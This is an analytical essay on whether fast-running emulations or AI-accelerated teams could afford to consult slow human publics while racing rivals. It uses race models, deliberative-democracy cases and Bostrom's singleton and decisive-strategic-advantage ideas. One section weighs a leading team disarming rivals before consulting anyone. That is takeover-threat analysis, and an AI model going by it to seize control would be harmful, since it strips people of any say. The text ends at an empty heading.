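# When accelerated teams would face no competitors to outrun them

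## Fast minds and the argument that rivals would stop them consulting

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would turn a particular human brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model of them. The model would think and behave as the original person does. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared this to moving a program onto a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can do that without understanding the program. Similarly, engineers with good models of synapses and cells might emulate a brain while knowing little about how the whole produces thought. The resulting software is called an emulation, an upload or, in Hanson's later abbreviation, an "em". Nobody has yet made one from a human brain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli,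 Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal.

Unlike a brain, a software mind can be copied by anyone who has the file, and the copy starts work with all the original's memories and skills. A software mind also thinks faster when it runs on faster hardware, which a brain can't do. Its speed-up is the number of subjective days (days as the mind experiences them) that it lives through in one calendar day. At a speed-up of 1,000, one calendar day holds 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years.

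An accelerated team is a group of such minds, or of people who work through comparably fast AI systems. Suppose the team wants to know what ordinary people think before it does something important. If it sends out a question and gets the answer the next morning, its members will have waited 2.7 years. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to talk mostly to each other and limit contact with humans.

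An emulation can avoid the tedium of waiting by running slowly or stopping. Rivals are harder to deal with, because a competing team that consults nobody does 2.7 years of work overnight. According to the race argument, this competition removes the teams that wait for slower people or forces them to stop waiting.

### The competitive baseline

The race argument is strongest in the world Hanson (2016) describes in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that emulations are cheap, that nobody can usefully redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks, and that they trade in competitive markets with little regulation. He is not recommending this world. He told Gizmodo that people need to know what is likely "if we do nothing" before they decide what to try to change.

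The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson's essay *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) says labour limits this rate, because factories can make machines quickly but skilled workers take decades to raise and train, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Emulations remove that limit because they run on computers, which factories can also make quickly. The economy might then double every month, or faster still. Most of this growth comes from copying workers. Hanson thinks the speed of emulated minds should add little, and he treats the contrary belief as a myth.

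Speed matters for other reasons. According to the abstract of *Variations*, a chapter of the same book, the first emulations run at about human speed, but most soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. Hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, so one mind at that pace costs about as much as a thousand at human speed. Managers and programmers run fast because it helps them coordinate. Slower minds also find that their jobs change before their careers end. At a speed-up of 1,000, the monthly doubling takes about 83 subjective years. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson guesses that the whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time, which would be one or two thousand years to its typical inhabitants.

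Wages fall almost to subsistence, which for an emulation is the cost of hardware rental and supporting utilities. Hanson expects nearly all wages to come within a factor of four of that cost once about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks are available. Most of the pay goes to copies of the thousand most productive originals, and these copies perhaps work 12 hours in each subjective day. Ordinary humans retire and live on investments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence, summarises the result as an economy too fast for humans to compete in.

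The low wages hinder a team that wants to consult at least as much as the speed does. A firm with comfortable profits can afford to spend a month asking the public what it thinks, but an emulation that earns little more than its rent can hardly afford to wait.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objected to Hanson's habit of reasoning from what humans typically do. He asked why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve. If he is right, the race argument becomes stronger, because such workers would consult outsiders only when their employers wanted them to, and the employers face the same competition.

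### How selection would displace a team that waits

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, sets out the mechanism most fully. As long as a skilled emulation can earn more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody profits by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall to the cost of the rent. Hanson had already described how this could happen without everyone taking part, using the example of emulated contract lawyers. If even a few accept copying at low pay, wages in the trade fall towards the lowest that any one of them will take, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of the lawyer who accepts that wage.

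Shulman argues that once wages are that low, a modest productivity advantage is enough to displace a whole lineage, meaning all the copies descended from a single original. Suppose one lineage produces 105 units of value on a given computer and another produces 100. The better lineage can profitably bid the rent up to anything below 105. At a rent of 103 it still makes money, while the other loses 3 units on every computer it runs and, if it lives on wages, can no longer pay for its own existence. If wages were well above subsistence, the less productive worker would only earn less.

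Shulman focuses on the advantage a group gains from self-sacrifice. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will give themselves up for its shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that care about their own survival would object to these practices, and so would lose to emulations that did not object.

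*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply, disputes how far this would go. He argues that keeping values identical across a large organisation is expensive, and that copies adapted to different tasks do not merge easily back into one mind. Property rights, contracts and trade already supply most of the coordination that Shulman wants from shared values. These are good reasons to doubt that a few superorganisms would absorb the economy, but they cast little doubt on the displacement itself. Hanson's own example is of farmers who lost out to others who used their resources better, without sharing values.

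Shulman's paper is not about consultation, but his reasoning still applies because it does not depend on where the advantage comes from. A team that stops to hear from slower people gets less done in a calendar day, just as it would if it slept. Unlike sleep, however, consultation may bring in outside information. Sandberg points out that fast decisions can be bad when they rest on too little data, and that no decision can rationally come before the information it needs. Where ordinary people know something the team does not, waiting for them might be worth the delay. The race argument therefore applies best to consultation that a team undertakes because it owes people a say, and less well to consultation that improves its work.

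Selection would also act on emulations' values. Hanson expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be most likely to repay the cost of their copies. Because lenders would plan ahead, this selection could change a population's values faster than ordinary "blind" evolution.

### Why a local rule would not be enough

A government could respond by requiring accelerated teams to consult, but Shulman doubts that one government could sustain such a rule. Regulation that holds back productive practices slows growth, and if economies doubled in perhaps weeks, a country that allowed those practices could quickly become dominant economically and militarily. Other countries might then drop their own rules to keep up. If they did not, the less regulated country could spread its practices as it grew, by force if necessary. Hanson made a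 similar argument about a ban on uploading. Without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, he said, some country would develop the technology anyway, so the ban would only delay it.

Bostrom (2004) gives the general form of this reasoning in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He asks whether evolution, left to itself, will go on producing things that people value, and describes two ways it might not. In one, uploads outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because this is efficient, until no complete conscious minds remain. In the other, the workers stay conscious, but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" is what succeeds, and humour, love, play and art disappear because they bring no competitive advantage. Consulting slower people could disappear for the same reason, if it takes time and brings no advantage.

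In Bostrom's view, a single power could not escape selection by protecting such activities at home. Selection would also act among powers, and those that cared only about productivity would outgrow the rest. He adds that powers expecting to lose may give up what they value before anybody has overrun them, so competition would take effect early. Something similar may already be happening with AI in cyber operations. Strategic decisions there are slow partly because somebody has to find out what human stakeholders want. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), fear that an adversary will hand such decisions to machines may do more to spread the practice than any real advance in what the machines can do.

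Bostrom concludes that if evolution does tend this way, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making power, which can solve its internal coordination problems and has no external competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code, and it might work by taxing some activities and subsidising others. Shulman allows the same exception. Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that the bad course is the default, or that it is not, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He also doubts that the less efficient side must lose an open conflict, because intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, and some of the less efficient may end up in the winning one.

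A more recent objection challenges the premise that competition destroys what people value. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk also posted as *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, Millidge argues that human values themselves came out of harsh competition. He gives the example of plankton, which compete intensely in a nearly uniform ocean. No single best plankton has replaced all the others, because when one species spreads, its neighbours gain by specialising against it. Several readers replied that trust and affection might survive among machines without extending to humans. That reply matters more for consultation than for values in general, because a population of emulations could be full of friendship and play and still never consult ordinary people.

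### The four premises

Without the particulars of any one scenario, the race argument needs four premises:

1. There are several rivals.
2. Consulting slows the team that does it relative to them.
3. Relative speed decides who survives or who rules.
4. The competition lasts long enough for that to matter.

If any one of these is false, the conclusion no longer follows, and for each there is a condition that would make it false.

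A team far ahead of everyone else has no rivals close enough to outrun it. At the extreme, it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the superiority to dominate all others, but a smaller lead might be enough for a while.

If a common rule held every developer to a pace that left time for ordinary people to answer, a team that consulted them would not fall behind its competitors by doing so. Sandberg mentions a modest precedent in proposals to add delays to stock markets to stop high-frequency trading. Claims for the value of a one-millisecond advantage in such trading range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

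A slower team can fall behind and still survive if its property and territory are protected from rivals. Bostrom distinguishes two ways agents can lose a competition. They can run out of resources and die out, or they can live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Protection prevents only the first, so a protected team might consult for as long as it liked but have less and less influence outside its borders.

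The transition window is the calendar time between the first accelerated teams and a settlement that ends open competition among them. If this window is short, competition has little time to replace one kind of team with another. The early effects that Bostrom describes need much less time. A team that merely expects to be overtaken might stop consulting in the first week.

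## What consultation costs a fast team and how much a lead can pay for

A team that is ahead of its rivals can wait for ordinary people without losing its lead, as long as the wait is shorter than the time the rivals need to catch up. Simple arithmetic shows how much waiting that allows, though it is only an illustration and does not come from the literature on emulations.

### The affordability condition

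Suppose that a team holds n consultations. Each takes t calendar days, and while it runs a share b of the team's work stops. If b is 1, everybody waits. If b is 0.25, three quarters of the work goes on at full speed. The consultations then delay the team by n × t × b calendar days. Let L be the team's lead, the number of calendar days its nearest rival would need to reach the point where the team is now. The team stays ahead only while

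n × t × b < L

This assumes that rivals never wait and that they advance as fast as the team does when it is not waiting. The team must hold its consultations one at a time, because each decision depends on the last answer, and its lead must not shrink for other reasons, such as leaks. It also assumes that the answers do not improve the team's work, which is pessimistic because some might. The condition leaves out any danger that grows while the team waits, whether or not it has rivals. A team that uses its whole lead ends up level with its nearest rival, so a careful team would keep some of it in reserve.

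A project that needs 100 subjective years of work takes 36.5 calendar days at a speed-up of 1,000. If one major decision comes up each subjective month, the team faces 1,200 of them, or one every 44 minutes of calendar time. Stopping all work for a two-day poll on each would add 2,400 days, or about 6.6 years. A six-month lead leaves time for about 91 polls, which would cover under 8% of the decisions. One three-month citizens' assembly would use up half of that lead, and the team would wait 250 subjective years for the result. To consult on every decision within six months, the team would need each answer in about three hours and 40 minutes.

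The speed-up does not appear in the condition, because a two-day poll takes two days off the lead however fast the team thinks. Speed matters indirectly, because a faster team makes more decisions per calendar day. With a poll on every decision, the project takes about 2,436 days, so the team averages 15 times human speed instead of 1,000. Faster computers would hardly help, because even if the work took no time, the 2,400 days of polling would remain and the average could not rise above about 15.2. The team has to wait for the public's answers, which creates the same limit that Sandberg describes in computing, where programmers call it Amdahl's law. Extra processors speed up a task only until what remains is a chain of steps that must happen in order.

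### How long real consultations take

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is one of the best-known cases of ordinary people influencing a national decision. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026), it had a chairperson and 99 randomly selected members who were broadly representative of the census. It met over twelve weekends and spent five of them on the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional clause that acknowledged the right to life of the unborn. The Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum* dates those five sessions to between November 2016 and April 2017, and says that members heard 25 experts and reviewed 300 submissions. Members used the fifth weekend to agree the wording of the ballots and vote (Citizens’ Assembly, 2017).

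The members recommended, among other things, that the constitution explicitly authorise parliament to legislate on the termination of pregnancy. A committee from both houses considered their report and in December 2017 recommended a referendum, according to the Council of Europe. On 25 May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change. The process took about 18 months from the first of the five sessions, but the members sat for only about ten days.

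A deliberative poll is shorter. It aims to find out what a representative sample of people would think after learning about an issue and discussing it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) describes how it built one for Meta, which owns Facebook. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and participants alternated between small groups and plenary sessions in which experts answered the groups' questions. A later forum had nearly 900 participants in five countries. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), a control group of 1,033 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but did not deliberate, so that the organisers could tell what the discussion had changed.

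In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, with six companies including Meta and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were more cautious about medical and financial uses, but open to them with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. It is less clear how the forum affected the companies. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's key focus areas. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings but mentions no product or policy that the company changed because of them.

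OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found that they matched about 80% of the time. The company adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others and set others aside, but it did not check the proposals with the participants. In an earlier exercise, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes, 1,000 Americans spent two weeks in June 2023 submitting and ranking statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had promised only to consider the outcome and respond.

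Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gathered opinions on a larger scale. It surveyed 51,993 Americans between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and treats the survey as a baseline (Anthropic, 2026). The company published the results on 12 June 2026 and did not name a decision that the results had changed. In one week of December, it also had an AI interviewer question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. An earlier experiment gave the public more direct influence, though only over a test model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests.

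The table converts these durations into the time a team at a speed-up of 1,000 would experience, and shows how many such consultations would fit in a six-month lead if all work stopped. The two-day poll and the three-month assembly come from the worked example.

| Consultation | Calendar time | Subjective time | Number in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day poll | 2 days | 5.5 years | 91 |
| AI interviews with 80,508 Claude users | 1 week | 19 years | 26 |
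| Irish assembly, sitting days only | about 10 days | 27 years | 18 |
| Ranking exercise with 1,000 Americans | 2 weeks | 38 years | 13 |
| Fieldwork for the survey of 51,993 Americans | 41 days | 112 years | 4 |
| Three-month assembly | 3 months | 250 years | 2 |
| Irish process, first session to referendum | about 18 months | 1,500 years | 0 |

Consulting more people adds little time, because they can all answer at once. A fast team could shorten the parts of the process it does itself. Anthropic published six months after its fieldwork ended, and if all of that time went to desk work, a team working 1,000 times as fast would finish it in under four and a half hours. The team could also ask an assembly to sit on consecutive days, although members would then have less time to reflect at home. But it cannot shorten the time people need to take in evidence and argue about it.

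The Irish process was by far the slowest of these and the only one that led to a constitutional change. These cases are too few to prove much, and the AI companies had no duty to follow anyone's recommendations. Even so, a two-day poll probably won't have the authority of an assembly whose report went to a parliament and then to the voters.

### Asking fewer questions

To fit 1,200 decisions into 91 polls, the team would have to ask about 14 at a time. Each poll would cover the next 14 subjective months, which last only about ten hours by ordinary clocks. But later decisions depend on earlier ones. If all 14 were yes-or-no choices, and each depended on the answers before it, a complete questionnaire would need 16,383 questions. In practice the team would have to ask about principles and then apply them itself.

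Sandberg points out that many human systems have layers that change at different speeds, with slow constitutions underneath faster laws and policies. The same idea appears in two recent proposals for AI. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values of an AI model. Developers seeking federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang (2026), want a citizens' assembly to make a still broader decision, how fast the most advanced AI should develop. That one decision might cover thousands of later ones, which developers would still make themselves.

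The public's answer may also go out of date. Several research teams with grants from OpenAI found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. An opinion that lasts one calendar day is still long enough for a fast team, because it covers about 33 of the decisions the team makes once a month in its own time. The greater risk is that the team consults the public during a passing mood and then applies the result for decades of its own time.

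The team could instead consult only before irreversible decisions. Sandberg's examples are using up a non-renewable resource and releasing information, and he notes that making such a choice hastily removes options that people might value once they know more. If no more than one decision in 14 is irreversible, a six-month lead is long enough for a two-day poll on each irreversible one.

Somebody must decide which steps are reversible, and the slow public can hardly check the whole list. Sandberg sees a similar problem in the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets. They stop the events their designers described in advance but may let through anything else, which creates a false sense of security. Deciding whether a step is reversible can also be a moral question. Making an extra copy of an emulation looks reversible to an engineer, who can delete the file, but the copy might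 reasonably call that killing. A long run of reversible steps can also commit a team to a course that nobody ever put to the public.

### Working while the answer is pending

A team that keeps working during a two-day poll will reach about 65 further decisions before the answer comes. If no decision depended on another, the team could run all its polls at once and finish the project about two days late. The 2,400-day figure comes entirely from the assumption that every decision has to wait for the one before it.

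Most projects probably fall somewhere between the two. Where decisions depend on each other, the team can guess what the public will say, keep working, and go back if the guess was wrong. It loses two days of work for each wrong guess, so b in the condition becomes the share of answers that differ from the team's guesses. A six-month lead is long enough to make up for wrong guesses on about 7.6% of the 1,200 decisions.

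Developers' guesses about the public do not seem that accurate. OpenAI's participants disagreed with its Model Spec about 20% of the time. If developers guessed wrong that often, the delay would be 480 days. Anthropic found that its constitution for Claude overlapped by only about 50% with the one the public wrote. If that meant a wrong guess half the time, the delay would be 1,200 days. Neither percentage measures how well a team would predict answers to strategic questions. Emulations might also predict better than companies, since they remember being ordinary people.

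Reversing a provisional choice may be harder than the arithmetic implies. By the time the public objects, the team's members have lived with the choice for five and a half years and may have built careers on it, so they would need unusual discipline to keep treating it as provisional.

Consultation adds no delay when the team has to wait anyway. Sandberg observes that the physical world is slow relative to a fast controller. Machinery responds slowly, and testing a system for rare faults takes as long as the faults take to show up. A team that has ordered a factory can hold a public assembly while the builders work. This might save a lot of time on a project full of construction and experiments, but it would save little or none on one that is almost entirely thinking.

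### Getting answers sooner

A standing panel saves time because its members learn the subject before anyone needs their answer. Frazier's council members would have a three-month briefing before starting two-year terms, and a government body could reconvene them if AI capabilities changed. The briefing would not delay a fast team if it took place before the project began, and a two-year term would be twenty times as long as the 36.5 days of work.

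However, to keep up with 1,200 decisions during a six-month lead, such panels would have to give an answer every three hours and 40 minutes, day and night, so the team would need several of them working in shifts. At each session they would have to absorb another month of the team's work. They would presumably get better at this, but as they learned more about the team's affairs, they would become less like the people they were chosen to represent.

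Meeting online saves travel, but the format can affect how well people deliberate. The British think tank Demos held three online sessions on social care with 41 residents of Camden, in London, partly by audio alone. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that several of them would have preferred to see each other throughout, and that starting with video was crucial for building relationships. Demos thinks such relationships are much of the reason people change their minds in a deliberation. If so, organisers who only ask questions will get answers sooner, but those answers may be the opinions people already held.

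Running more slowly does nothing to protect the team's lead, but it makes the team much easier to talk to. It also adds little time if the team has already committed to polling on every decision. At a speed-up of 100, such a project takes about 2,765 days, only 13% longer than at 1,000.

### When ordinary people cannot follow

All these savings assume that people can still understand the questions they are answering. Sandberg's paper describes two gaps that open when computing speeds up but people do not: a "cybernetic gap" between a process and the people or systems meant to control it, and an "ethical gap" between the process and the human world that is supposed to set its goals.

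He explains the first with control theory. A controller that reacts late is using old data, like a helmsman who steers by where the boat was and makes it swing from side to side. Once the controller can no longer track the system at all, its corrections can suddenly do more harm than good. A team that stops all work during a poll avoids this, because its situation hasn't changed when the answer arrives. A team that keeps working preserves its lead, but the advice it receives is about circumstances that are five and a half years old for its members. Lowering b therefore reduces how much of the lead consultation uses up, but also makes the answer less useful.

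Moral judgement also takes time. Sandberg mentions drone pilots, who need time to be morally responsible but become the slowest part of the system as the machines around them improve. His other example is nuclear missiles. They take about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, roughly enough for a telephone call between leaders, but about five between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves hardly any deliberation to speed up.

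Sandberg also thinks that people must be able to respond meaningfully to each other to have relationships, including those that make them members of one society. Organisations already sideline colleagues who reply slowly. The people an accelerated team polled would have more of its reasoning to catch up on every morning, and the team might go on polling them correctly long after its members had stopped thinking of them as colleagues or neighbours.

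### Delegates who run as fast as the team

Empires faced a slower version of this problem. As Sandberg notes, a capital cannot hold a province that can prepare a rebellion before troops arrive, and one remedy was to give local governors the power to act quickly. The equivalent here would be to scan a random group of citizens, with their consent, and run the emulations at the team's speed. Ninety-nine emulations could complete the Irish assembly's ten sitting days in about 14 minutes. All 1,200 two-day polls would take 2.4 calendar days, which even a short lead could cover.

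The delegates would be ordinary people on the day of the scan. If they ran alongside the team, they would live through a century of its affairs while the citizens they represented lived through five weeks. Sandberg suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", a limited amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity, and that the amount of change matters more than the time it takes. A hundred years among fast minds would probably use up that budget. The delegates might become wiser than the citizens, but nobody could assume they still represented them.

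Starting fresh copies from the original scan for each decision would prevent the drift. But these copies would know nothing of the team's history, so the team would have to brief them every time and could influence them by choosing what to include. After 1,200 decisions there would also be 118,800 copies left over, and someone would have to keep them running, pause them or delete them.

AI systems that predict what people would say avoid that last difficulty, but their mistakes can be hard to notice. When OpenAI tried an automated method of turning its participants' comments into rules, the method missed something a researcher had inferred from the comments about how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI acknowledges that it would have to go back and ask people directly to be certain what they want, and that a heavily automated process may not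 have enough legitimacy. It would also matter who runs these systems. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents wanted the user to approve important actions before an agent completed them. If ordinary people kept the same right over their delegates, the team would again have to wait for every decision they insisted on approving. It might still have enough time. A six-month lead would cover one three-month assembly to settle the principles and 45 two-day polls on irreversible steps, with delegates handling the rest, but would leave almost no time to spare. A one-month lead would cover 15 polls and no assembly.

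## A single team far ahead of all others

A six-month lead eventually runs out, however carefully a team divides it up, unless the team can stop its rivals from catching up. How useful a lead is for consultation therefore depends on both its length and what the team can do before it runs out.

### Temporary leads, decisive advantages and singletons

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) illustrates the value of a temporary lead with a method for controlling an AI system that needs six months of further work once the rest of the system is ready. A developer more than six months ahead can finish this work and still be first, while one in a tight race may lose the lead to someone less careful. Bostrom adds that a developer with a large enough lead could for a while accept a safe system that is less efficient than an unsafe one, such as one that runs a hundred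 times slower. A team that polls the public on every decision slows down by nearly as much, averaging about 15 times human speed instead of 1,000.

A decisive strategic advantage is much larger than an ordinary lead. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. If the holder leaves its rivals alone, they keep working, and the advantage may shrink back into an ordinary lead. If the holder stops them, for instance by taking control of the computers they need, it no longer has to worry about how many days ahead it is.

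A leading team that stops every rival and keeps the power to do so creates a singleton, a world with one highest decision-making power. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that this power be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. He also thinks life from Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form one, but he includes slow and democratic routes that don't require one team to get far ahead.

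A team that wants to consult the public would find it hardest to do so between gaining a decisive advantage and using it. Ordinary people would probably want a say in whether to disarm everyone else more than in any other decision. But if a three-month assembly on that question said no, a team with a six-month lead would have three months left, and its rivals would know what it had been considering. The team would therefore be tempted to disarm its rivals first and ask afterwards. A permanent monopoly would end the time pressure from rivals, but it would also remove the outside powers that might restrain the team.

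Historical cases don't clearly show how big an advantage one group needs to dominate others. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on this part of Bostrom's book, one reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease happened to help the Spanish and that many local rebels joined them. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first atomic bombs without restraint. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

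The economics also look unfavourable to a small group. One estimate in that discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to raise its productivity about 10,000-fold to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs. In his view, a decisive advantage requires a very fast and unexpected change in capability.

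Accelerated teams might bring about such a change. If a leader and its rival both run at a speed-up of 1,000, a lead of one calendar month amounts to 83 subjective years of work. In ordinary history, 83 years separate the first battle between ironclad warships from the atomic bomb. This comparison overstates the leader's advantage, because the designers of those weapons also had 83 years to use factories and test sites, while an accelerated team's factories and test sites would still run at roughly normal speed. A month's lead might be overwhelming in software and mathematics but barely noticeable in manufactured hardware.

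Others doubt that any project could get so far ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes their case in order to dispute it. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They also argue that trade and theft spread new techniques among many projects, and that when one project pulls ahead, the others form coalitions against it. The objection is strong against a permanent monopoly but weaker against a temporary lead, since a team can stay three months ahead of its imitators without producing more innovations than all of them combined.

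### The leader has to know that it leads

A team that doesn't know it is far ahead has no more freedom than one in a close race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that overestimating a rival's capability may lead a developer to put too much into capability and too little into safety. The same mistake would also reduce the time it spends on consultation. A team that is six months ahead but believes its rival is two weeks behind can justify only seven two-day polls, though it has time for 91.

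The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the team knows of one rival that is six months behind, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a secret project is only a month behind. If it spends five months on consultation, it accepts a one-in-five chance of losing the race. To avoid that risk, it has to act as though its lead were one month, even though the secret project may not exist. One month is enough time for 15 polls but not for an assembly.

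Theft would be unusually rewarding in a race between emulations, because a thief who copies a leading engineer's file also gets the engineer. A long consultation gives thieves more time. If the chance of a successful theft were 5% in each calendar month, it would be about 26% over six months. The team also can't ask the public about a decision without describing it, and rivals can read the description. A team that relies on secrecy for its lead may have to choose between keeping the secret and asking the public a meaningful question.

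A rival can also overtake the leader by luck. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up or pass the leader. A six-month lead is then only the average time the rival would need to catch up. Even if the leading team can measure the gap today, it can't rule out that the rival will close it with a discovery next week.

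Bostrom argues that openness makes close races more likely. If all teams have the same algorithms, only differences in computing power and data separate them. A larger field is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each of ten close rivals had a one-in-ten chance of being willing to proceed without safeguards, the chance that at least one would be willing is about 65%.

### How a gap in capability turns into room for caution

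*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of how cautious a leading team can be without losing the race. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so adding one unit of safety lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability.

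The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where nobody cares who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the example of a firm with an enmity of 0.4, which regards another's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

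Now let every team know every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

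s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants the highest safety level that does not provoke its rival, so it chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues report the same result.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The second team would then get 0.3 whether it lost or lowered its safety level enough to win, so it gains nothing by lowering it. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%, although the gap is the same.

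Large gaps between the top two teams are uncommon when capabilities are drawn at random, as they are in this model. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, two teams are at least 0.5 apart in a quarter of races. With five teams, the top two are that far apart in only about 3% of races. At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five.

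If no team in the model knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, lower than the two thirds they face when they know everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but the same formulas imply the opposite when one team is far ahead. A team that knows it leads by 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.8, rather than the 0.5 it would choose without that knowledge. Knowing the gap makes the race safer whenever the gap is larger than 0.5, which is the case in one race out of four. In the other three, the teams learn that they are close and choose a lower safety level.

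Consultation can only partly stand in for safety in this model. Like safety, it slows a team down and so lowers its score. But every team gains from its own safety, because a winner that takes no precautions destroys the prize, while a rival that sees no value in consulting ordinary people loses nothing by not doing so. Such a rival will drop consultation altogether whenever that lets it win, so the leader stays ahead only if consultation lowers its score by no more than its lead. The last column of the table shows this variant, which is not part of the original model.

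| Gap in capability | Leader's safety at enmity 1 | Leader's safety at enmity 0.5 | Leader's consultation if the rival sees no value in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Friendlier rivals therefore reduce what a team gives up for safety but not for consultation, unless those rivals are completely indifferent to who wins. This agrees with the affordability condition, which also assumes rivals that never wait. Consultation that catches real mistakes belongs partly in the safety columns, because a rival would also have a selfish reason to do some of it.

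A leader could also reduce the enmity. Bova and colleagues study a pledge in which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner must donate half, and the losers value the donations as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 falls in effect to 0.5. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety then doubles to 0.6. If the losers regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, it rises only to 0.48. But a winner on this scale may be strong enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce its pledge, in which case the pledge depends on the winner's goodwill.

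### An experiment on being ahead and behind

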